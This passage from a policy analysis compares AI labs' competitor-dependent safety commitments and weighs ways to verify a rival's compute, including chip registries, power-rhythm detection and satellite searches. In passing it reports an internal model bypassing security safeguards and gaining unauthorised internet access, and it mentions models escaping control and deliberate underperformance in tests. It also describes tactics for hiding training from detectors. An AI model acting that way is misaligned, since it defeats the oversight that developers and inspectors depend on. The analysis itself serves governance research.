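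This matters for estimating a lead because faster research would show up first in unreleased models. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All five are American, so this work doesn't reveal h₂ for a Chinese rival.

### Acting without a reliable estimate

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that better intelligence gathering cannot solve this problem. Experts disagree about what present systems can do, and new methods make forecasts based on compute unreliable. A state cannot be sure what its rival has invented or stolen. In 2023, Americans discovered that Chinese hackers had been inside their critical infrastructure for years. Secrecy also keeps a government's own analysts from knowing everything their side knows. Nobody can tell whether the uncertainty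 will grow or shrink.

Drexler concludes that no state can be confident of winning, and that such confidence would be dangerous because a rival sure of losing might take extreme, perhaps nuclear, measures. He recommends policies that make sense however the race stands, such as defensive technology, shared safety standards, and inspections that confirm limits without exposing secrets.

The 2026 estimates support him only in part. They differ by a factor of four or five, but all fall between about two and ten months. A plan that needs two months, such as an urgent repair of the main web browsers, fits within nearly all of them. Replacing vulnerable encryption throughout an economy may take years, which is longer than any of the estimates. The disagreement matters for plans that fall in between, and a better test would be useful for those. The true gap could still lie outside the range because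 of hidden models or sudden leaps.

A policy that holds up under uncertainty gives something up, as the worked example from the start shows. A limited release lost 3 units if no rival had the system and 5 if one did. It was never the best choice for a developer who knew which was true, but it was never more than 3 units worse than the best choice, whereas a full release or waiting could be 10 units worse. Drexler goes too far when he says that his proposals have minimal strategic downsides. By his own account, trustworthy inspection first requires provably secure software. A state that relied on inspections before they worked would repeat the mistake of 1972.

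Arbel and Tokson argue that a lead in AI is short and worth little. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, but OpenAI then overtook Google. After OpenAI's o1 showed that reasoning models worked, rivals redirected their research within months. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips have lasted decades, but those leads depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy.

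The estimates support the claim that leads are short, at least for public models. It is less clear whether the follower moves quickly because of the leader. The lag would stay steady at a few months if American releases sped up Chinese companies' progress, but also if both advanced independently at the same rate.

The claim that a lead confers little advantage is weaker. Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking task a model can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, a model six and a half months ahead can complete tasks 2.2 times as long. The benefit depends on decisiveness, and it could be large for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, before defenders catch up.

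A short lead could also grow if AI speeds up research. Suppose a company is six months ahead and its AI then triples the pace of its research for half a year, while its rival continues at the old pace. The company makes 18 months of progress and the rival makes six, so the lead grows to 18 months. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would last, because research usually brings diminishing returns and progress would run into limits on hardware and electricity. If they are wrong, the rival would have little warning, because the company could do all of this before it released anything.

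## Company safety policies that depend on what competitors have

Estimates of the gap between AI developers differ by months, but Anthropic has promised to act on its own estimate. Its Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of voluntary rules for managing the risk that its models cause a catastrophe. Since February 2026, some of the rules have applied only when the company knows certain things about its competitors. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have rules that depend on competitors, but those rules work differently.

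### Anthropic's three commitments

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Its commitments about competitors are in an appendix. The two strongest concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross a threshold for automating AI research.

A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic sees or expects AI progress at twice the pace it would have without much help from AI. For this second test, automation must plausibly explain much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring even faster progress. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so if more computing power and better methods would normally multiply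 the effective scale of AI training by 9 in a year, they would instead multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met when AI only makes up for a slowdown in other kinds of progress.

The strictest commitment applies when Anthropic is ahead, meaning that it has built or is about to build a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, delaying development and deployment as needed until it can. The commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

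Anthropic also promises to protect its models at least as well as careful competitors protect theirs, and to delay until it does. This promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, so one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from it.

The weakest commitment concerns individual safeguards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, and the company could adopt something similar at no greater cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but it does not have to delay anything.

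Anthropic can often learn about a single safeguard from what a competitor publishes. But it cannot know that it is ahead without knowing what every competitor has built in private and will build soon. If Anthropic is 95 per cent sure that it is ahead of each of six competitors, and those judgments are independent, it can be only 74 per cent sure that it is ahead of all six. It would have to be more than 99 per cent sure about each to be 95 per cent sure about all six.

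### When the evidence is missing

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies, and says it will then use its best judgment. It would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it does not have to pause without evidence.

Anthropic also needs clear evidence of a lead before it must delay, but it can end the delay as soon as it stops believing it has that lead. A false alarm about a competitor could therefore end a useful delay. The rule gives more protection against the opposite mistake, in which Anthropic overlooks a rival and gives up its position for nothing. That is a natural choice for a company, but false alarms drove the Manhattan Project and the American missile build-up.

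In the version of the opening worked example where waiting loses only 4 units, waiting is the better choice unless the probability of a matching capability is above 83 per cent. Suppose Anthropic counts its evidence as clear when it puts that probability below 10 per cent. Between 10 and 83 per cent, waiting would still be better, but the appendix would not require it.

Anthropic has had trouble telling whether even its own work has crossed the threshold. In August it reported that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, but that most of the relevant researchers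 at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

On 9 November Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. The next day it announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A company that can miss an acceleration in its own laboratory is unlikely to date a competitor's progress accurately from outside.

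The announcement may satisfy half the condition for the strictest commitment, because Anthropic now expects to reach the required level. Anthropic would still need clear evidence that nobody else will reach it soon. Such evidence seems unlikely, since OpenAI matched Mythos Preview within weeks in the spring.

Secrecy makes such evidence harder to get. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators a great deal of private data but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The worry is sensible, given how quickly OpenAI reacted to a rumour about mathematics. But if OpenAI had a rule like Anthropic's, the redactions would make it harder for OpenAI to learn whether it was ahead. If every company adopted the rule and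 kept its evidence secret, even a company with a long lead might never have to wait.

Anthropic applies stricter rules when the risk from the whole industry is high and it wants to go ahead partly because other developers' models are dangerous anyway. Its published risk report must compare the company's abilities and safeguards with those of competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about competitors plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

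### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI starts from the opposite default. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, it must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model with dangerous abilities, whatever its competitors are doing. It may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only on four conditions:

- OpenAI rigorously confirms that the risks have really changed.
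- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

OpenAI therefore has to produce evidence before it relaxes its requirements, whereas Anthropic is obliged to wait only if it has evidence. If OpenAI suspects that a competitor has a secret model, its requirements don't change. A public release is much easier to check, because OpenAI can test the product and try to get past its safeguards. The framework's detailed wording covers systems that a competitor has developed, not only those it has released, but OpenAI could seldom confirm anything about a system it couldn't test.

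A company can stay safer than a competitor and still raise the overall risk. Suppose a competitor's model refuses 60 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's refuses 95 per cent. If the refusals are independent, a criminal who tries both has a 43 per cent chance of getting help from at least one. If OpenAI lowers its figure to 65 per cent, its safeguards are still better than the competitor's, but the criminal's chance rises to 61 per cent. The condition on overall risk would rule this out if OpenAI applied it honestly. But OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, and it would be doing so while a competitor was taking its customers.

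The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some measures for the whole industry, since they would do little good if only one developer adopted them. The company's own adoption of the framework's protocols may also depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The framework doesn't specify how many must do so, or how anyone would verify that they had. Competitors' policies are usually public, but outsiders can't easily see whether the companies follow them.

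| Rule | What the company has to know | If it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | That no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It need not delay |
| Anthropic, with careful competitors | Who has such models or soon will, and how well they contain the risk | It need not delay |
| Anthropic, on single safeguards | That a competitor has a better one | It need not change anything |
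| OpenAI | That a competitor's high-risk system lacks comparable safeguards | Its requirements stay in force |
| Google DeepMind | Whether other developers follow similar protocols | Unspecified |

OpenAI's rule is the safer one when capabilities are hidden, because the company cannot relax its safeguards just because it does not know what rivals have. But a company may be unable to keep such a promise when a competitor pulls ahead, and this problem led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

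### Why Anthropic gave up its earlier promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment did not depend on competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a complete rewrite of the policy, and Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause if its models' abilities far outstripped safety research.

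Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it had not made sense "to make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. The new policy's reasoning is that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and to influence the others. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

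The old promise was also less firm than it sounded. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not have similar ones. On this view, by rewriting the policy, Anthropic disclosed in advance what it would probably have done under pressure.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, accepts part of this defence, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow. It calls the new risk reports a welcome step but notes that they still rely largely on what the company chooses to disclose about itself. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This concern is reasonable because Google DeepMind's framework already makes the company's conduct depend on what others do.

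Anthropic's argument is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get a dangerous ability from a careless competitor's model, one more well-protected model may add little harm. The argument is weaker when the danger is a model escaping its developer's control, because each additional model is another chance for that to happen. It also assumes that the company that continues development is more careful than its competitors, which every company can believe of itself. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

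Anthropic's own speed also affects how close its competitors are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues for a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company's good practices spread to others, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as well as towards better practices, and that even its best practices are woefully inadequate. If he is right about the race, Anthropic may help create the close competition that frees it from its duty to wait.

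### Companies that held back in 2026

Both companies have nevertheless slowed down without knowing exactly what their competitors had. In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. That month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

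OpenAI could make these decisions without estimating anyone's lead, because the danger came from its own models. In the terms of the worked example, suppose release would do 10 units of harm whatever a rival has, and waiting would lose 4 if a rival has a matching capability. Waiting is then better even if the rival certainly has one. Oppenheimer's committee and Nixon's advisers had reasoned similarly.

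OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited less than two months longer than planned. Companies have a commercial reason to hold back a model that ignores its instructions, because it is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The episode is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if a model were safe for paying customers but dangerous to everyone else, or if fixing it took a year.

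Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November. On 30 November, it postponed this first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei's main reasons, quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, were to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and the quality of its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, the company might extend the delay, and it was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens already moved.

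These reasons, like OpenAI's, concern the company's own model. Neither Lotz nor Nolan mentions the appendix on competitors, and Anthropic did not need that appendix, because the policy lets the company pause at any time.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent at the next opening after it paused, even though it had joined the stock market only that month. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution, because rumours that the company had made a breakthrough against encryption had spread over the weekend. It does suggest that a short, explained delay need not frighten them.

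Anthropic also promised to try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research to improve later models. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for models that are significantly more powerful.

If a company trained such a model every three months and its research stopped completely during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by about 15 per cent and a 90-day wait would roughly double it. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models. The lengths also make sense given the competition, because a company with a lead as short as the one Mythos Preview gave Anthropic could wait two weeks and stay ahead, but would be behind after 60 days. The longer wait is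 therefore much easier to accept if every company has to observe it.

### Offers to pause if others do

AI leaders have often spoken in favour of slowing down together, as Hassabis and Amodei did in January 2026. On 5 June, Anthropic called for a coordinated slowdown among the leading laboratories but did not pause alone, according to The Next Web. It argued that a pause by a single laboratory would achieve much less, according to a summary from Fudan University. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which briefly made it the clear leader in publicly available AI.

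In September, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described similar appeals from OpenAI. Laboratory employees had their own petition, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Sam Altman responded to the calls for pacing by supporting safety tests, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the day Anthropic announced its delay, he and OpenAI president Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

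None of these statements commits anyone to a pause. In his November essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants democratic governments and companies to govern the pace together, and the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. This position is consistent with his answer in January, when he doubted that anyone could enforce a pause, but it is much narrower than an offer to stop if others stop.

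Conditional offers to pause are also weak evidence of what a leader would do, because the leader gives up nothing until the condition is met. Suppose half of all leaders would really pause. If all of them make the offer, and so do 80 per cent of the others, hearing it raises the probability that a leader is sincere from 50 to only 56 per cent. An action that requires a sacrifice is stronger evidence. If 60 per cent of the sincere leaders would delay a training run to their own disadvantage, and only 20 per cent of the others would, seeing a delay raises the probability from 50 to 75 per cent. The 2026 delays are weaker evidence than that, because both companies had their own reasons to wait.

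An offer to pause would mean more if it specified what would count as evidence that others had paused. Anthropic's appendix comes closer to this than the speeches do, because it at least describes situations in which the company must act. The company could define "clear evidence" and "significant lead" in the framework on the pace of AI development that it plans to publish by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

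Outside evaluators could supply some of the evidence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with evaluators who have access similar to employees'. An evaluator with such access at every leading company could tell Anthropic whether it was far ahead without revealing how anyone's models worked. But the answer would itself be valuable, and a company that learned it was only just ahead might hurry, as states do in the race model with public information. METR's assessments still do not cover Chinese companies. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but neither country would learn from it what the other had built.

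## Verifying a rival's AI work through its computing hardware

Outside evaluators can examine an AI company's models if the company invites them, but a government can't count on such an invitation from a rival country. A model is also a file, which its owner can copy and hide. Most proposals for verifying a rival's statements about its AI work therefore focus on compute, the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

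Chips are much easier to track than files because they are physical objects with serial numbers and very few companies can make the best ones. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also use a lot of electricity. The largest AI data centre on Epoch AI's list, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in Indiana, draws 1,037 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, argues that compute is easier to control than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI.

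### Checks at declared sites

Suppose two countries agree to limit the training of very large models, and each gives the other a list of its AI data centres. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) is the basis for much of the later work on checking such lists. Shavit wanted a system that would work even if a government's hackers tried to defeat it.

The system starts with a registry in which chip-making countries record every chip as it leaves the factory and owners report where each one goes. Inspectors then choose chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the registry. This check also shows whether an owner has secretly resold any chips.

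Chips could also report their own locations. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. Delaying the answer would only make the chip seem farther away, but a smuggler could make it seem nearer by extracting its secret key and putting it in another device near the server. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think current chips probably aren't secure enough to prevent such tampering.

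Shavit also proposed that chips keep a log, because a chip's location does not show what it is computing. At random moments, the chip's built-in software would briefly stop the chip and copy the part of the model in its memory. It would then store a hash of that copy, a short fingerprint that matches only that exact data. The random timing prevents the owner from swapping in a harmless model just before the copy. In Shavit's example, each chip does this once every ten days on average, so about 95 per cent of the chips in use during a 30-day period would have at least one record.

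Inspectors can then catch a large training run by examining very few chips. Suppose a country has registered two million chips and uses 100,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each chip that the inspectors pick at random has a 5 per cent chance of belonging to the run and, if it does, a 95 per cent chance of holding a record of it. They would need to examine 48 chips to have a 90 per cent chance of finding the run, and 95 chips to have a 99 per cent chance. (If the rule allows training up to some limit, only records made after the run passes the limit count.)

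Small training runs are harder to catch. Shavit calculated that it would take about 232 inspectors to have a 90 per cent chance of finding any run of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips within 30 days of its end. That is fewer than the 280 inspectors that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. About twice as many chips exist now, which would roughly double the number of inspectors needed.

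A fingerprint alone does not show whether the training broke a rule, so the owner would also have to keep a transcript of each run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original, so the inspectors would repeat only some parts and check that the results match the fingerprints. If the owner has faked 2 per cent of a transcript, checking 100 random parts will expose the fraud 87 per cent of the time. If the owner has faked only one part in a thousand, the same 100 checks will expose it less than 10 per cent of the time. For this reason, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) says that such replays take little compute but give statistical guarantees, which are weaker than a cryptographic proof.

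*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Its system records the values that pass between blocks of the model's layers, and a customer can later pick any small region and have a protected part of the processor recompute it. But the system protects customers from a dishonest supplier, which is an easier problem than protecting one state from another.

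Inspectors could also monitor the data entering and leaving a site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that records all of a cluster's traffic, so that auditors can later compare it with the work the owner declared. Tightly limiting the connection speed also helps, even if a little information still leaks. At 5 kilobits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years, according to MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

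An electricity meter can give evidence of AI training without any access to the chips. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Chips that are only answering users' questions don't produce this steady rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that tracks the rhythm as it drifts. It recognised at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

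Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector. It hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. In small experiments, training this way also needed roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result.

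All the power data came from a simulation, so the detector may do worse at a real site. It recognises a rhythm in power use, so other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. Even at the false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, a government that tested 500 sites every day would get a false alarm every two days on average. Still, a meter could reveal a secret run within a day, while Shavit's monthly samples could take weeks. The models of stopping showed how much a short detection lag can matter.

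### How much of this exists

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines these checks into six layers. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use separate devices: network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and spying. Each layer should eventually be able to detect violations on its own, both at declared sites and elsewhere, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

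If each of the six layers had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, and each failed independently of the others, together they would catch 98 per cent of violations. But Baker and colleagues expect that cheats will be able to get around the technical layers until research has advanced a good deal. The three layers that rely on people would catch 88 per cent by themselves if they failed independently, but only 50 per cent if they all failed together, which could well happen if a government frightened its staff into silence.

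Harack and colleagues concluded that states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their scheme needs special monitoring hardware in the data centres, and a separate data centre that both sides have checked and that can examine sensitive information without revealing it. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, such as rapid improvement in algorithms, which makes their conclusion that verification is achievable more persuasive. But five years is much longer than the measured gap between American and Chinese models, which is less than a year.

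*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its own operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner could tamper with them. By one estimate that Ansari cites, secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would be common between 2032 and 2034.

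| Check | State in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | In use | Do not show what the chips compute |
| Billing records and electricity meters | In use for other purposes | The host may control them |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Could start soon | Depend on how loyal the staff are to the host |
| Location signals from chips | Technically possible, but not yet a legal requirement | An owner may tamper with the chip |
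| Detecting training from power use | Tested on simulated data | Other work can look similar |
| Re-running parts of a training run | Research systems | Can miss small frauds |
| Recording all of a site's traffic | Schematic design | Both sides must trust the device |
| Secure logs and counters inside chips | Proposed | Most existing chips lack them |

### Looking for undeclared sites

A country that plans to cheat will probably leave its secret data centre off the list. Satellites can find a large one, mainly by its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts can estimate a site's capacity quite precisely by combining pictures of its chillers with building permits and hardware specifications. Infrared images help too, because a working data centre stays at a steady temperature through the day. Analysts can't reliably tell an AI data centre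 from an ordinary one using either kind of picture.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from one study, in which a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies with sharper images may do better.

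These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. A government could put its chips underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, although they consider the upper end difficult.

The sea is a less promising place to hide a data center. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that a government could supply an underwater site with the 150 to 200 megawatts that 100,000 chips would need, and that seawater would cool it well. Repairs would be the main problem, because technicians couldn't walk in as they could at an underground site. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the work had an unexpected interruption about once every three hours. At the same rate of failure, 100,000 chips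 would have one every half hour.

Analysts can also start from the number of chips in the world and subtract those they can account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.4 million or so belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million. That is about as much compute as the largest known data centre has, so chip accounting alone cannot rule out a secret site of that size. But a million H100s would draw well over a gigawatt, which would be very hard to hide from satellites. Together, the two methods give a much lower limit on hidden compute than either does alone.

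A rival could also spread its chips over many small sites. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines groups of as few as 16 H100s, the largest number that an owner could leave unregistered under a treaty MIRI has drafted. A group of 16 uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, and runs day and night. Power companies already find hidden loads of about this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The local utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 per cent.

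A careful cheat would hide each group behind the electricity meter of a larger business. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use enough power to hide one. A run of 10²⁶ operations over two years would need about 130 groups. Fewer than 3,000 random inspections a year would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. By comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 13 groups, so the same chance of finding one would take about 24,000 inspections a year.

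A cheat would gain little by finishing the run sooner. Completing it in three months instead of two years would take about eight times as many groups, so each inspection would be eight times as likely to find one. The chance of discovery before the run ended would still be about 95 per cent.

Parshall's numbers depend on trustworthy electricity records, free access for inspectors, and inspectors who never overlook a hidden group. They also leave out sites that generate their own power off the grid. These assumptions are reasonable for a government looking for a rogue company at home, but not for the United States looking for a secret project in China, where the government can control the records and refuse entry.

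At that point much depends on people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests secure channels for whistleblowers, financial intelligence to spot unusual hiring or chip rentals, and sting operations to catch researchers willing to join a secret project. If 200 people knew about a hidden site and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one reported it that year. But people who fear the same police and believe the same official story do not decide independently, and the Soviet biological weapons program kept most of its secrets for many years despite its enormous staff.

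### What a chip count implies

Suppose that these methods together convince a government that its rival has no more than 100,000 hidden chips. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and training uses 40 per cent of that speed, then in 90 days they can perform

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is more than 90 times the compute that DeepSeek used to train V3. The result depends on several guesses. An H100 runs about twice as fast when it uses less precise numbers, which would double the total. A run of 180 days would also double it. A careful government would state the bound as a range and plan for the top of that range.

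The meaning of the bound also changes over time, because better algorithms produce the same results with fewer operations. Parshall uses 3 times a year for the recent rate of improvement in algorithms, and 1.5 times a year for the rate if a treaty restricted research. The table shows how many chips would later be enough to do in 90 days what 100,000 chips can do in 90 days today.

| Years from now | Algorithms improve 3 times a year | Algorithms improve 1.5 times a year |
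|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 33,000 | 67,000 |
| 2 | 11,000 | 44,000 |
| 3 | 3,700 | 30,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 13,000 |

At the faster rate, it would take just over two years for a site with today's abilities to shrink below 10,000 chips, the size that satellites can reliably find. At the slower rate, it would take more than five and a half years. A treaty that limits compute would therefore have to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring in more sites to check. Shavit replies that the most advanced models may always need very large amounts of compute, so inspectors could still find the runs that matter most. That is reasonable if the danger comes from being at the frontier, but it does not help if a particular ability, such as breaking into computers, is dangerous at any date, because small sites will eventually reach it.

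A bound on compute limits what a rival could have trained under certain assumptions, but it does not show whether the rival trained anything or how capable the result was. DeepSeek, for example, nearly matched Grok 4 with far less compute. A rival could also steal a finished model instead of training one. To measure capability, inspectors would need to test the model itself. Baker and colleagues include such tests in their scheme, but only for models that a country declares. Harack and colleagues list deliberate underperformance in tests as an open problem.

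The bound is still useful to a laboratory that fears a rival. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the rival has a matching capability, and then learns that the rival has surprisingly few chips. If 20 per cent of rivals with the capability would have so few, and 60 per cent of those without it, the probability falls to

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 1/3.

With the first set of costs in the opening worked example, where the threshold was one half, the laboratory would switch from releasing to waiting. A low chip count can reveal a false alarm in this way, but a high count is much weaker evidence that the rival has the system, because the rival may be using its chips for something else.

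### Old chips, small sites, secrets and dishonest hosts

Millions of existing chips lack the secure logs that Shavit wanted. He acknowledged this problem in 2023, when there were hundreds of thousands of such chips, and expected them to matter less as newer ones overtook them. In the meantime, inspectors could attach network taps and power meters to existing chips, as Baker and colleagues propose. These devices would make up for the missing logs on chips that inspectors can find, but not on those with unknown owners.

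Training across many small sites is a more serious problem, because it weakens the assumption that large models need large buildings. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) concludes that a well-funded developer could train large models on groups of chips that are each too small for any proposed registry to cover. Each group trains its own copy of the model, and the developer combines the copies only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections are fast enough. This wastes some compute, especially with many groups.

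Rahman recommends tracking chips, auditing accounts, protecting whistleblowers, and limiting the memory as well as the speed of unregistered groups of chips. The memory limit should help because each group must normally hold a whole copy of the model. Parshall adds that somebody has to visit each group about once a year to fix it, so a large network needs technicians who know about it. These measures would make dispersed training expensive and risky for a company, but a state that controlled its own police, tax records and power grid would have much less to fear from them.

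States may also refuse inspections to protect their companies' models and data, and to hide how their armies use them. A device that records everything a data centre does would let anyone who broke into it spy on that work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could confirm compliance without exposing such secrets. For example, inspectors can compare Shavit's fingerprints without seeing the model. But somebody must eventually re-run part of the training, which requires the real data. Several proposals therefore include a neutral data centre that neither side can secretly control, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

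The host might also cheat by tampering with the chips, which it holds for years. Shavit accepts that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security. He relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards, because most such attacks leave marks. Ansari likewise argues for seals that show tampering, like those the IAEA uses, because unbreakable seals are unrealistic.

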